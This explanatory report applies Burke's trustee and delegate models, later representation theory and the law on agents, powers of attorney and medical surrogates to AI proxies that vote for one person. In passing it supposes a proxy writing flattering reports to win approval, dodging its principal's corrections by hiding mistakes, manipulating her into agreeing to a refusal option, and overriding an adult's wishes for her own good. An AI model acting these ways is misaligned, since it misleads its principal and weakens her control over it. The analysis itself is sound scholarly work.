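# Trustee and Delegate Models of Representation for AI Proxies

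## What are trustees, delegates and AI proxies?

In political theory, a delegate is a representative who does what the people they represent want, even when the delegate disagrees, while a trustee uses their own judgment about what is best. The distinction grew out of arguments over members of parliament, and it now applies to AI proxies too. An AI proxy is a software agent that speaks, decides or votes on behalf of one identified person, whom lawyers would call its principal. Its designers have to decide how it should vote when the principal's instructions, likely answer and interests conflict. They also face the question of whether a vote cast by software is the principal's vote at all, which has little to do with how good the decision is.

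### The Bristol election of 1774

The best-known defence of the trustee model comes from Edmund Burke, an Irish-born writer who sat in the British House of Commons from 1765 to 1794. He first represented Wendover, a "pocket borough", meaning a seat whose patron in practice chose the winner. In the 1961 pamphlet *Bristol and Burke*, Underdown observes that Burke and his patron largely agreed about politics, which left Burke close to a free agent. He therefore had little reason to ask whether a member must obey his voters.

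Bristol, the kingdom's second city and port, gave him one. It had about 5,000 voters, many of whom closely followed any question that affected the city's trade. A radical group, the Independent Society, had tried to instruct the city's two sitting members to vote for the reform of Parliament. The attempt failed, and soon afterwards the society adopted its own candidate, Henry Cruger, a merchant from New York who had lived in Bristol since 1757.

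The poll ran from 7 October to 3 November 1774, according to *The Bristol Poll Book*, the printed list of those who voted. Lord Clare, one of the sitting members, gave up after the first day. Burke was still in Yorkshire when his supporters nominated him on the second day. The final count was 3,565 for Cruger, 2,707 for Burke, 2,456 for Matthew Brickdale (the other sitting member) and 283 for Clare. Bristol sent two members to Parliament, so Cruger and Burke won.

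When both men thanked the crowd, Cruger said that voters had a right to instruct their members and that he would feel bound to follow their instructions. Burke rejected this idea outright. In his *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, he agreed that voters' wishes should carry great weight with their member, but denied that the member should give up his own judgment to any man or group of men.

Burke acted on this view in 1778, when he backed proposals to relax the restrictions on Irish trade, which the Bristol merchants believed would badly damage their own business with the colonies. Their corporate body, the Society of Merchant Venturers, organised petitions and deputations to Parliament and sent a circular letter to every city and borough in the kingdom. Some of Burke's closest friends were among the critics. He declined to face them in Bristol and instead sent letters explaining why he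 thought they were wrong. He and his constituents then quarrelled over a bill to soften penalties for debt and over relief for Catholics. By the election of 1780 he had not visited the city for four years. He did so badly on the first day of polling that he withdrew, and his party's leader, Lord Rockingham, found him another pocket borough.

The 1780 Bristol election is weak evidence about whether voters there preferred trustees or delegates. The Econlib editor who introduces Burke's speech attributes Burke's withdrawal to discontent with how he had voted. Underdown, who works from the correspondence of the time, gives a fuller explanation. The main reason Underdown gives is that Burke never tried to work with Cruger, either at Westminster or in Bristol. Burke also had almost no election committee, the American war had impoverished many of his backers, and opposing the government in wartime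 looked unpatriotic. On this account, the policy quarrels only put the result beyond doubt. Cruger, who had promised obedience, lost heavily at the same election, which Underdown attributes to Burke's supporters staying away.

Neither man was a pure example of his model. Burke did what his constituents asked when he saw no harm in it. At the request of six merchants, he got Parliament to amend a clause that put a heavy duty on Indian corn, and he received a public letter of thanks. Cruger, who had promised to follow his constituents' instructions, was also drawing a pension of £500 a year from the British government and supplying the War Office with information about America.

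### Delegate, trustee and mandate

Burke used neither "delegate" nor "trustee" in the speech. He attacked "authoritative instructions" and mandates that a member is "bound blindly and implicitly to obey", even against his own conviction. Such a member would resemble an ambassador at a congress of hostile powers, each one an "Agent and Advocate" for his own side. The delegate is the figure he had in mind, which Econlib's *Miscellaneous Writings* describes as a "mere agent of the local electorate". A delegate may think an instruction foolish, and may tell the voters so beforehand, but then votes as they have asked.

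A trustee in politics holds power over other people's affairs and uses it for their benefit as the trustee judges best. Burke preferred this kind of representative to a delegate, and said that a member owes the voters "not his industry only, but his judgement". In the same speech he calls his judgment and conscience "a trust from Providence", meaning that he holds his own faculty of judging in trust and answers to God for its use. The modern term is closer to the trustee of private law, who manages property for someone else's benefit.

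Trustees are not free to ignore the people they represent. Burke wanted constant and open communication with his constituents, and he said that a member must in all cases prefer their interest to his own. Delegates owe that much as well. The two part company only when the representative has listened, has set self-interest aside, and still thinks the principal is wrong. As long as they agree, nobody could tell from the voting record which kind of representative was at work. (Burke also held that a member should put the good of the nation before that of Bristol, which is a separate claim about whose good counts.)

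A mandate is the set of instructions and limits under which a representative acts. This definition is wider than Burke's, for whom a mandate was a binding order, and more useful for proxies. A mandate can dictate a single vote, set a boundary such as "never vote to raise my fees" and leave everything within it open, or hand over the decision entirely. Politicians also claim a "mandate" after winning an election, but they often mean little more than that they won, which is too vague to guide a proxy.

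Delegates and trustees differ in how they decide what their mandate leaves open, so the tightness of a mandate does not by itself determine which of the two a representative is. Suppose a principal says only "handle the housing votes for me", which leaves nearly everything open. A delegate would decide how to vote by working out what the principal wants, and a trustee would do so by working out what is best.

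### AI proxies, advisers and AI politicians

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), an excerpt from the book *Rewiring Democracy*, describes how a proxy could work. The software learns a person's political views from their voting history and earlier conversations. On a new ballot question, it needs to consult the person only when it cannot confidently infer their answer from that record. The person can correct its guesses, and both the person and the software learn from these corrections how often it should ask. In the most radical version, millions of these proxies debate and vote on legislation in a single assembly, and consult the people they represent on the issues those people care about most.

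The excerpt uses "proxy" both for software that helps a person decide how to vote and for software that votes. This report calls the first an adviser and the second a proxy. Websites that suggest candidates or ballot choices after a few questions are simple advisers, and AI Frontiers expects personal assistants to do the same job with far more sophistication. A person can reject an adviser's recommendation before voting, but a proxy votes without any further action by the person. If it makes a mistake, the vote has already had its effect by the time the person hears of it, if they ever do.

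Software becomes a proxy through authorisation, the prior grant of power to act in someone's name, however capable it is. Even a crude script that votes for someone is a proxy. A superb model that only makes suggestions is an adviser, but the same model would become a proxy if its user gave it the power to vote. AI Frontiers treats authorised voting in public elections as much more speculative than advice, and suggests that proxies may appear first outside government. It mentions proposals for AI proxies to cast the shareholder votes that investment funds control.

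An AI politician, unlike an AI proxy, would be software that holds one seat or office on behalf of a whole electorate. It would be in the same position as Burke, who represented both the 2,707 people who had voted for him and those who had not. When the debt bill came up, a merchant who was owed money and a debtor in gaol had reason to want opposite things, and no member could have obeyed both. Anyone who represents many people has to weigh their conflicting wishes before casting a single vote. An AI proxy doesn't have to do this because it has only one principal. Any conflict between Ana's view and her neighbour's is dealt with later, when the votes are counted. So an argument about what members of parliament should do may fail for proxies if it depends on there being many constituents to reconcile.

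AI Frontiers also describes possible AI representatives for children, animals and future generations. Most members of these groups could never have authorised a representative, so these systems fall outside the definition of an AI proxy.

### Stated wishes, predicted wishes and interests

Burke told his constituents that he owed something to their wishes, opinions and interest. These three terms matter most for a proxy.

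Stated wishes are what the principal has told the proxy about the matter. They may be a precise instruction or a passing remark, and they may be a day or several years old.

Predicted wishes are what the proxy infers the principal, as they are now, would say or choose if asked. A claim about what they would want after a year of studying the subject is closer to a claim about what is good for them. A prediction can be wrong, and asking the principal is a direct way to check it.

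A principal's interests are what is good for them, whether or not they want it. Asking the principal does not settle what those interests are, because people can be mistaken about what is good for them, or know what is good for them and prefer something else.

Predicted wishes were not a separate consideration in the quarrel at Bristol, although members of parliament have always had to guess what their voters want from thin evidence. AI Frontiers describes the usual signals from voters to their representatives as coarse, listing an election fought on a handful of issues, some polls and a few conversations. A proxy could have years of one person's messages to draw on, which makes prediction a serious alternative to instruction. A delegate could then do either what the principal said or what the principal would say now. These usually agree, but when people change their minds without announcing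 it, the proxy has to choose between their stated and predicted wishes. A trustee still looks to the principal's interests. Human fiduciaries, people whom the law binds to act for another with loyalty and care, have also had to rank instructions, predicted wishes and interests.

### Ana's vote

The following case is invented. Ana uses an AI assistant that, among other things, places trades for her. The assistant's users are to vote on what it should do when a user's choice looks harmful to that user. There are three options:

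- (A) The assistant complies.
- (B) It warns the user and then complies.
- (C) It refuses in a list of specified cases, which includes trades of the kind Ana makes.

Ana has an AI proxy, separate from the assistant, and the proxy must cast her vote.

In January Ana told the proxy that no company should overrule her. This is the only thing she has told it that bears on the question, and it supports A. The proxy predicts from the messages she has written since then that she would pick B if offered the three options today. C would serve her interests best, because she has been losing money on the trades that the assistant places for her, and under C the assistant would decline them.

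So the proxy would vote for A if it followed Ana's stated wishes, B if it followed her predicted wishes, and C if it followed her interests. Each basis has a weakness. Ana's January remark was general, and she made it before the vote came up. She has never confirmed the prediction. The losses are documented, but the proxy would still have to judge that a refusal would be good for her, and she is an adult who has not asked it to make that judgment.

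Choosing among A, B and C settles what the proxy owes Ana, but not whether the resulting vote is hers. Suppose a company she has never dealt with builds a model of her from her public posts and enters a vote for B in her name. Even if she would have picked B, she gave nobody the power to vote for her, and most people would deny that the vote was hers. Now suppose she did authorise her proxy, and it read her messages carelessly and voted for C. The proxy has failed her, and if C wins she will have an assistant that refuses her trades, but the vote may still count as hers.

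Bristol's merchants were in something like the second position. They thought Burke had failed them over Ireland, but his support for the Irish proposals still counted in the Commons like any other member's. It is harder to say whether that support was Bristol's. By Burke's own account it was not, because a member once chosen "is not Member of Bristol, but he is a Member of Parliament". That answer does not work for a proxy, because it has no seat of its own, and if the vote it casts is not Ana's, it is hard to see whose it could be.

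## Which arguments for trustees and delegates hold when one person is represented?

Burke gave three arguments against binding instructions. One was that a member of Parliament does not belong to Bristol, and the other two concern judgment and deliberation. He had in mind a member with thousands of constituents, and the arguments apply differently when the representative is software with a single principal.

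### Burke on judgment

Burke argued that a representative owes the voters judgment as well as hard work, and betrays them by giving up that judgment to their opinion. He thought government was a matter of reason, so a question before Parliament has better and worse answers, and a member who thinks hard about it may find a better one than the voters did. He conceded that if government were a matter of will, the voters' will ought to prevail over the member's.

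For a proxy, the argument therefore depends on whether some answers to the question are better than others, and whether the proxy is more likely than its principal to find the better ones. Ana's vote involves both fact and will, in Burke's sense. The amount of money she would keep under option C is a question of fact, and a proxy with access to her trading records could well estimate it better than she does. But how much she minds a company refusing her orders is a matter of will, and the proxy has no better access to that than she has. Researchers have compared language models prompted as delegates with models prompted as trustees, but such a comparison needs a standard for what makes a vote better, and on matters of will the obvious standard is the principal's own.

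Even if the proxy does judge better, it could give Ana its reasons and let her decide. That was much harder for Burke, who had thousands of voters to persuade by letter and speech. A proxy that warned Ana about her losses and then voted as she told it would have given her its judgment as well as its industry. Burke's argument still holds for votes that Ana has no time or wish to consider, or whose reasoning she cannot follow.

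### Burke on deliberation

Burke also objected that instructions put the decision before the discussion. Under instructions, he said, one group deliberates and another decides, perhaps three hundred miles from those who hear the arguments. This objection is serious in the Commons because members there can amend a bill and change each other's minds. If they all arrived with fixed orders, they could do little more than count votes.

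An instruction to vote for A doesn't pre-empt any debate on Ana's ballot, because the three options are fixed and nobody argues with her proxy before the count. The objection does apply in the assembly that AI Frontiers imagines, where millions of proxies debate legislation. Suppose another proxy there proposes an option D, under which the assistant waits a day before placing a trade that looks harmful. Ana has said nothing about D, and a proxy that could only repeat "A" might lose her a compromise she would have liked.

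But the proxy could ask Ana, whereas an eighteenth-century member could not consult his constituents in the middle of a debate. The proxy needs discretion only when questions arrive faster than she is willing to answer them. Even then, it could use that discretion to work out what she would want done about D. So the argument from deliberation supports a looser mandate, which a delegate can have as easily as a trustee.

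### Burke on the nation and the district

Burke described Parliament as the assembly of "one nation, with one interest, that of the whole". He thought that if Bristol had an interest or a hasty opinion plainly opposed to the good of everyone else, its own member should be as unwilling as any other to act on it.

This argument is much weaker when a proxy represents one person, because counting the votes already weighs Ana's interests against those of other users. If her proxy gave up her interests for the general good before the vote while her neighbour's proxy pursued his, the result would favour the neighbour. If Ana wants to vote for what is best for everyone, a delegate would do so because she wants it.

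Jackson (2024) draws a similar distinction in *Public and Private Fiduciaries*, which objects to applying the private law of agents and trustees to politicians. She argues that a private fiduciary serves identifiable individuals whose interests others can identify objectively, while a public official serves a diverse population in conflict with itself. Judges and demagogues who claim to know what such a population wants end up substituting their own views. A proxy for one person is like a private fiduciary in this respect, so Jackson's objection is no reason to stop it from acting as a trustee. But not all of Ana's interests can be identified objectively. Her trading losses are easy to see, but how much she values running her own risks is much harder to observe.

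Burke's idea of an interest also fits the representation of one person badly. In *The Concept of Representation*, Pitkin (1967) shows that Burke thought of interests as few, broad and largely economic, such as the trading interest or the agricultural interest, and as existing independently of the people they affect. Birmingham elected no members of Parliament, but Burke thought Bristol's members represented it because both cities shared the trading interest. He almost never wrote about the interest of an individual. If interests were like this, Ana would hardly need a proxy, since anyone who voted for the interest of small investors would already represent her. A proxy that serves her interests has to find out what is good for her in particular, and she is the main source of evidence about that.

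### Equality and accountability

One argument for delegates is based on political equality. If every citizen's will should count equally, a representative who overrides the voters gives their own view more weight than the voters' views. In a constituency, a delegate can achieve this equality only roughly, because they can at best obey the majority. The argument is stronger when the delegate represents one person, because there is nobody else to obey.

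The case against trustee proxies becomes stronger again when many people use the same software. Suppose 300,000 voters out of a million have trustee proxies built on one model, and that model has a mistaken idea of what is good for people who trade. The model could misdirect a large part of those 300,000 votes at once, whereas a member of Parliament who made the same mistake would misuse one vote in the chamber. Each proxy would vote for a different person's good, but all of them would rely on the same model's idea of what is good. Delegate proxies built on the model run a similar risk when they have to guess what their principals want, but a much smaller one when they have instructions.

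Delegates are also easier to hold to account, because the principal can compare the vote with her instruction. To check a trustee, she has to work out whether the vote served her, which may take years and remain in dispute. Delegates keep this advantage when they represent one person, but only if they follow wishes she has stated. If a proxy acts on a prediction of what Ana wants, she has no instruction to compare with the vote and has to ask herself whether she would have voted the same way.

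Voters who cannot dismiss a member for several years also have a reason to bind that member with instructions. Ana can dismiss her proxy at any time, so she has less need to bind it, provided she finds out how it votes.

### The imperative mandate

The strictest version of the delegate model is the imperative mandate, under which representatives must carry out voters' instructions and may lose their seats if they do not. *Who's Afraid of the Imperative Mandate?* (Tomba, 2018) traces it to the Middle Ages, when many towns and assemblies had their own political authority and no single state monopolised power. A deputy from one of these bodies was much like an ambassador, a role Burke refused. Tomba considers the system incompatible with the modern state.

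The French Revolution broke with it. The constitution of 1791 declared that deputies represented the whole nation and not the department that had elected them, and that nobody could give them a mandate. Radicals in Paris defended the practice all the same, and it came back in the Paris Commune of 1871 and later in the German workers' councils. Tomba also finds it in present-day populist movements. The Venice Commission's *Report on the Recall of Mayors and Local Elected Representatives* (2019) names Italy, France, Germany, Spain and Moldova among the countries whose constitutions now forbid it. (The commission advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law.)

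Some of the reasons for the ban are close to Burke's. Members represent the whole country, and the Venice Commission ties their freedom to the idea of a representative and deliberative democracy. Another reason is that a free mandate protects members from their own party as well as from the voters. Some countries had threatened members who changed party with the loss of their seats. In 2009 the commission had some sympathy with the aim of stopping members from selling their mandates to the highest bidder, but it concluded that the principle of a free mandate should prevail.

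A proxy that fills in a ballot neither speaks for a nation nor deliberates, so the constitutional case against binding a member is no argument against Ana binding her proxy as tightly as she likes. The worry about parties does apply, because the company that runs the proxy can alter or withdraw the software, which puts it in something like a party's position. To guard against this, Ana needs a rule that nobody except her may instruct the proxy, but she does not need to give it a free mandate.

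### Pitkin on mandate and independence

Pitkin calls the dispute between the two models the mandate-independence controversy, and argues that it has no consistent answer when framed, as it usually is, as a choice between them. Pitkin thinks each side is right about part of what "representation" means. Someone who regularly does the opposite of what constituents want is more like their guardian or ruler than their representative, even if this benefits them. But someone who only carries out orders isn't representing them either, because the constituents are then acting for themselves and using that person as a tool.

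She also rejects the idea that representatives should imitate the people they act for. In her example, she has only one principal, Jones, who is bad with figures, and she represents him at a financial conference. Jones himself would panic and probably choose wrongly, and it surely isn't her job to do the same on his behalf. The remaining options are to do what he would want or what would be best for him. The example is a warning for designers of AI proxies, because a perfect model of Jones's behaviour would reproduce his panic.

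Between complete obedience and complete independence, Pitkin lists several intermediate positions. They could almost be settings in a proxy's software, and they lead to different votes for Ana:

- A proxy that may act only on explicit instructions would abstain, unless Ana's general remark in January counts as an instruction to vote for A.
- If it had to consult her before doing anything new or controversial, it would ask her.
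- If it could act on what she would want until she instructed it, it would vote for B.
- If it could do what it thought best except where a promise bound it, it would vote for C, as long as it had promised her nothing to the contrary.

Pitkin argues that representing people means acting in their interest and in a way that is responsive to them. She thinks people's wishes and interests normally agree, so a representative should not often be at odds with what the represented want. A representative who is at odds with them owes them an explanation of why, in this case, what they want is not in their interest. This duty exists because the represented, unlike an infant in someone's care, can act and judge for themselves, and so can weigh the explanation and reject it. Thomas Hobbes, who based representation on prior authorisation, required no such explanation. Burke's letters to Bristol about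 the Irish trade partly met Pitkin's standard.

A proxy's explanation would be of much use only if it came before the vote, since Ana may not be able to reverse the vote once it is counted. A language model can also write a plausible justification for almost any vote, so Ana learns something only if the reasons it gives are the ones that led to its choice.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, Pitkin thinks theorists should not try to reconcile the paradox in the concept of representation. She sets two outer limits and leaves a wide range of positions between them. Where someone stands in that range depends on their broader view of politics, including what kind of questions they think political questions are and how capable they think the governed are. The same person could reasonably want a trustee for a technical vote about data formats and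 a delegate for a vote about whether software may refuse an adult's orders.

### Rehfeld's three choices

Pitkin keeps the two models and sets limits on both. Rehfeld (2009) argues in *Representation Rethought* that the distinction between them is flawed because it combines three separate choices: whose good the representative aims at, whose judgment the representative uses, and how responsive the representative is to sanctions such as losing the next election.

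Burke's speech describes a representative who aims at the good of the nation, uses his own judgment, and does not let the threat of losing his seat decide his vote. The textbook delegate does the opposite in all three respects. But a member could also aim at Bristol's good alone and use his own judgment about how to achieve it, and neither "trustee" nor "delegate" describes him. He is one of eight possible types, since each of the three choices has two options.

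Much of a sanction's effect on politicians comes from their fear of losing their seats, which may lead them to change course before voters act. Ana's proxy has no career or income to lose, so a sanction can't work by punishing it. Ana can instead change how it votes next time, by correcting its record of her views or rewriting its instructions, or she can revoke its power to vote.

The closest equivalent to revocation in human politics is recall, in which voters remove a representative before the term ends. The Venice Commission treats recall as a matter of political responsibility, unlike removal for breaking the law, which is a sanction. It also distinguishes recall, which is a corrective for particular occasions, from the imperative mandate, which binds a representative to the voters' will all the time. Ana can therefore let her proxy use its own judgment and keep the power to switch it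 off.

The person represented would be worse off with a proxy that changed its behaviour to avoid her edits, because it could do so by keeping her from noticing its mistakes. A deterrent has to target the company behind the proxy, which can lose customers or a lawsuit.

In the table, a proxy is "more" responsive if the principal can change its vote by correcting or revoking the proxy at any time beforehand, and "less" responsive if it follows a policy that the principal cannot change until a fixed term ends. For the AI politicians, the voters have that power instead. Rehfeld wrote about legislators and did not propose the AI designs.

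| Whose good? | Whose judgment? | Responsive to sanction? | A possible AI design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | The representative's | Less | An AI politician that holds a seat for a fixed term |
| Everyone's | The representative's | More | An AI politician that voters can retrain or remove at any time |
| Everyone's | Someone else's | Less | A proxy locked for a year to an expert panel's view of the public good |
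| Everyone's | Someone else's | More | A proxy that votes for what its principal thinks best for everyone, and accepts corrections |
| The principal's | The representative's | Less | A trustee proxy that its principal has chosen not to be able to overrule until a set date |
| The principal's | The representative's | More | A trustee proxy that its principal can correct or dismiss at any time |
| The principal's | Someone else's | Less | A script that carries out an old instruction whatever the principal says later |
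| The principal's | Someone else's | More | A delegate proxy that asks when unsure and learns from the answers |

Burke belongs in the top row and the textbook delegate in the bottom one. The trustee proxy that Ana can correct or dismiss at any time has only one of Burke's three features, the use of its own judgment, so someone who rejects Burke's view of Parliament could still want one. Less responsive designs can also be useful. If Ana expected to be rash on the day of the vote, she might prefer a proxy she could not overrule that morning.

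### Anticipatory and gyroscopic proxies

Representatives also differ in what guides their decisions. In the traditional picture, politicians make promises during a campaign and then keep or break them. *Rethinking Representation* (Mansbridge, 2003) discusses three other forms that political scientists had described more recently, two of which add to the understanding of proxies.

Anticipatory representatives try to do what voters will approve of at the next election. An anticipatory proxy would try to do what Ana will approve of when she reads its report, which may differ from both what she said in January and what she would say today. She might choose B now but, after another month of losses, be glad that her proxy had voted for C.

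However, a proxy that aims at later approval has an incentive to write a more flattering report instead of casting a better vote, since either can earn approval. Developers who train assistants on users' ratings have a similar problem. Mansbridge's criteria for the newer forms of representation are mostly deliberative, which for a proxy would mean asking whether its reports leave Ana better informed about the vote.

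Gyroscopic representatives instead follow their own principles and their own ideas of common sense and interest. Voters control them mainly by choosing the right person. This form of control seems to suit software that nobody can punish. Ana could choose a proxy after seeing how it votes on several hundred test questions, a test that few candidates for Parliament would agree to take.

But the proxy's principles would come largely from its developer. Unless Ana told it something about herself, it would vote according to the model default, the position a language model takes when it has no information about a principal. Politicians also live under most of the laws they pass, which gives voters some reason to trust their judgment. Ana doesn't have that reason to trust her proxy, because it will never have a trade refused if it votes for option C.

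## How does the law rank stated wishes, predicted wishes and interests?

Pitkin left a wide range of positions open between the delegate and the trustee. Courts and legislatures have to be more definite, because people make binding decisions for others every day. The law has no single ranking of stated wishes, predicted wishes and interests. The ranking differs for agents, trustees of property, holders of a power of attorney, and relatives who speak for hospital patients. Lawmakers wrote these rules for people and organisations, and whether any of them binds software or its developer is a separate question. But the designer of Ana's proxy could copy any of them.

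### Agents and trustees

In law, an agent is someone who agrees to act on behalf of another person, the principal, and under that person's control, as a broker does. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006) is a private body's summary of the rules that American courts apply. It gives an agent two duties that can seem to conflict. The agent must "act loyally for the principal's benefit" (section 8.01) and must "comply with all lawful instructions received from the principal" (section 8.09).

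Section 8.09 makes no exception for instructions that would harm the principal. The more specific duties of loyalty help explain why. They forbid an agent to take a benefit from a third party, act for the other side, help the principal's competitors, or use the principal's property or secrets for anyone else. These duties protect principals from agents with divided loyalties rather than from their own choices. An agent who thinks an instruction is foolish can say so, and can resign under section 3.10, but cannot stay on and disregard it.

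Section 2.01 applies when an agent has no instruction on a point. The agent has authority to act if, when acting, the agent "reasonably believes", from what the principal has conveyed, "that the principal wishes the agent so to act". So an agent may act on a prediction of the principal's wishes, provided the principal supplied the evidence for it.

If Ana's remark in January was an instruction about votes like this one, a proxy under these rules would vote for A. The remark may not have been an instruction, because she was talking about what companies should do rather than telling anyone how to vote. In that case, the proxy could vote for B if it reasonably believed she wanted B, although it is debatable whether messages she wrote to other people convey anything to the proxy. It could not vote for C, however large her losses, because nothing she has conveyed suggests she wants it to.

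Agency law also uses predictions to stop an agent from acting. Under section 3.09, authority ends when circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal "no longer would assent" to the agent's acting. If Ana's recent messages make it clear that she no longer wants option A, her proxy might lose its authority to vote for A without gaining any to vote for B. It would then have to ask her or abstain.

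The person who sets up a trust, called the settlor, writes its terms. The trustee manages the property under those terms in the interests of the beneficiaries, who usually cannot tell the trustee what to do. According to Jackson, private fiduciary law mainly serves the freedom of the settlor or principal who granted the power. Where their instructions don't cover an issue, she writes, fiduciary duties approximate what they would have wanted if they had thought of it when giving the instructions.

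If Ana's proxy were a trustee, she would be both settlor and beneficiary. If she had written terms telling it to protect her savings, it would have to vote for C even if she objected at the time of the vote, unless she had kept the power to change the terms. She wrote no such terms, so to fill the gap as Jackson describes, the proxy would estimate what Ana would have wanted in January, when she gave it her only guidance on the matter. She might well have picked A then, whereas the prediction that she would pick B is about what she wants today.

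### Powers of attorney

A power of attorney is a document that authorizes someone (the agent) to act for its author (the principal), often over money and property. An agent's authority to do something ordinarily ends when the principal loses the capacity to do it, but under section 3.08 of the American Law Institute's summary, a written document can let that authority continue, and powers of attorney often do. The same agent may therefore begin serving a principal who can give orders and still be serving them years later, when they no longer can.

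Section 114 of the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a model statute that American states can adopt, covers the agent's duties. The West Virginia Legislature's *Agent's duties*, that state's version of the section, requires the agent to follow the principal's "reasonable expectations to the extent actually known by the agent" and, "otherwise", to act "in the principal's best interest". The power of attorney cannot waive this duty. The Maine Legislature's *Agent's duties* keeps the duty to follow known expectations but replaces the best-interest duty with the standards of care that apply to trustees.

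Neither version has a step for predicted wishes. Holders who know what the principal expects must follow it, and those who don't must go by what is good for the principal. Much therefore depends on what counts as "actually known". A daughter who has often heard her father say he will never sell the house knows what he expects. A program that reads his emails and estimates an 80% probability that he expects this has only inferred it, and that inference probably doesn't count as actual knowledge.

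Ana's single remark in January could lead to any of the three votes under this rule:

- If it expressed an expectation that her proxy would back assistants that simply obey, the proxy votes for A.
- Taken literally, the remark rules out only C, because under B the assistant still does what she says after warning her. The proxy would then choose between A and B in her best interest. It would probably choose B, since a warning costs her little and might save her money.
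- If the remark was too general to create any expectation about this vote, her best interest alone decides, and the proxy votes for C.

The prediction from her messages plays no part in any of these results, even the one that ends in B.

### Medical surrogates

A medical surrogate makes treatment decisions for a patient who cannot make them. The usual order is known wishes, then predicted wishes, then interests. *AI help in predicting the patient's will?* (Technical University of Munich, 2025) describes how this works. Ideally, the patient has left a living will. If not, relatives or legal representatives must determine the patient's presumed wishes. If an acute emergency makes that impossible, the doctors act in the patient's best interests.

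Most American states also tell surrogates to make the decision the patient would have made (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007, *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*). Lawyers call this standard substituted judgment. A surrogate deciding whether a comatose patient should start dialysis is supposed to work out what the patient would have chosen, not what the surrogate would choose in the same position.

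Suppose Ana fell into a coma the day before the vote, and her proxy followed the medical order. If her January remark did not settle the matter, the proxy would vote for B. Under section 114, the same silence led to C. The results differ only because the medical order has an extra step for predicted wishes.

Surrogates do not always keep to this order. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a national survey in which American physicians largely agreed that what the patient would have wanted should come before the patient's best interests. But it also cites a study in which 78% of surrogates, mainly white, educated American women, focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences. For *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, researchers interviewed 26 experienced surrogates about software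 that predicts what patients want. Five said they would not use it, because they based their decisions on the patient's best interests.

### The UN committee's alternative to best interests

The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, the expert body that monitors the UN disability convention, rejects the last step of the medical order, a judgment about best interests. Its *General comment No. 1 (2014)* gives guidance on article 12, which guarantees people with disabilities equal recognition before the law. If it is not practicable to determine what someone wants, even "after significant efforts have been made", the committee requires the "best interpretation of will and preferences" instead. It also holds that safeguards must respect a person's right "to take risks and make mistakes", and it objects to authorities who treat a decision with bad consequences as grounds for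 taking away the power to decide.

The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities mainly objects to what it calls substitute decision-making. The original text of its general comment listed three features of such regimes, joined by "and": they remove a person's legal capacity, they let someone else appoint the decision-maker, and they base decisions on objective best interests. *General comment No. 1 (2014) Corrigendum* (2018) changed "and" to "or", so the committee now objects to a regime even if a best-interests basis is the only one of these features it has. Substituted judgment is different, despite the similar name, because the surrogate tries to follow the person's own preferences. The committee would still object to it if a court had first removed the person's legal capacity.

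Many countries have not followed this guidance. In recent observations collected by the International Disability Alliance (2025), the committee expressed concern about the number of people under guardianship in Finland and told another state to abolish "all forms of substituted decision-making". These observations are not legally binding.

The general comment concerns people with disabilities, but a designer could apply its standard to everyone. Ana's proxy then could not use the fact that she has been losing money to justify a vote for C. It would have to interpret her January remark and later messages in the way that makes the best sense of both, which points to A or B.

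Skowron (2019), in *Giving substance to 'the best interpretation of will and preferences'*, argues that the committee's standard applies to the process of interpretation and is not simply a matter of predicting the person's preference accurately. People may have no preference about a matter until someone raises it with them, so trying to interpret their preference can create it. This can happen in supportive ways, such as offering a new option, or abusive ones, such as undermining the person's confidence. A test that only compares the final interpretation with the person's final preference cannot distinguish between these, because the two may match in both cases. Under such a test, the interpreter also gets credit for the person's work in making up their mind. Skowron uses the other rights in the convention to define a good process.

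Ana may never have considered a warning. If her proxy describes B and she likes it, the proxy has helped her form a view. But it could also take her through her worst trades until she doubts she can manage her own money, and then get her to agree to C. Its report that she wants C would be accurate, but on Skowron's account the process would still be abusive.

### How well surrogates predict

Substituted judgment works only as well as the surrogate can predict what the patient would want. Researchers usually test this by describing hypothetical situations to patients, asking which treatments they would want, and separately asking their surrogates to guess the answers. One study described a patient on a breathing machine, in a coma after a stroke, and asked whether doctors should try to revive the patient if their heart stopped. A 2006 review by Shalowitz and colleagues covered 16 such studies,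 with 151 scenarios, 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, and 19,526 paired answers. Surrogates were right about 68% of the time. Surrogates whom patients had chosen did no better than next of kin, and several studies found that physicians did worse than either.

Newer figures are similar. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* reports a median agreement of 71% across the studies it reviews. The middle half of the results fall between 64% and 75%, and the range is 33% to 100%.

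It is less clear whether talking about treatment beforehand helps. The 2006 review found that it did not. The dementia review includes a 1994 study in which surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were considerably more accurate, and a 1997 study in which surrogates did better after listening to the patient talk about their values. *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, cites research in which such discussions only made surrogates less likely to say they did not know, so they became more confident without becoming more accurate. A proxy with the same fault would be dangerous if it consulted its principal only when it was unsure, as the one AI Frontiers describes does.

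Some of the errors may have arisen because surrogates were judging what would be best instead of predicting what the patient would want. According to a review cited in *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate*, accuracy improved when researchers specifically told family members to use substituted judgment. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that surrogates believed in respecting their partner's wishes but could not entirely put their own aside, and suggests that differences in attitudes to risk explain some of the mismatch.

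A high percentage can also be misleading. In one scenario from *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 patients chose between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment after a stroke, and their surrogates predicted 96% of the choices correctly. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so anyone who answered "yes" for every patient would have been right 97.5% of the time. The researchers also calculated kappa, a measure that corrects for the agreement chance would produce:

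κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Surrogates also said "yes" in 195 cases, so chance agreement is 0.975² + 0.025², or about 0.951. Kappa is then (0.96 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951), or about 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Across the study's four scenarios, surrogates were right 76.5% of the time, but kappa ranged from −0.02 to 0.18.

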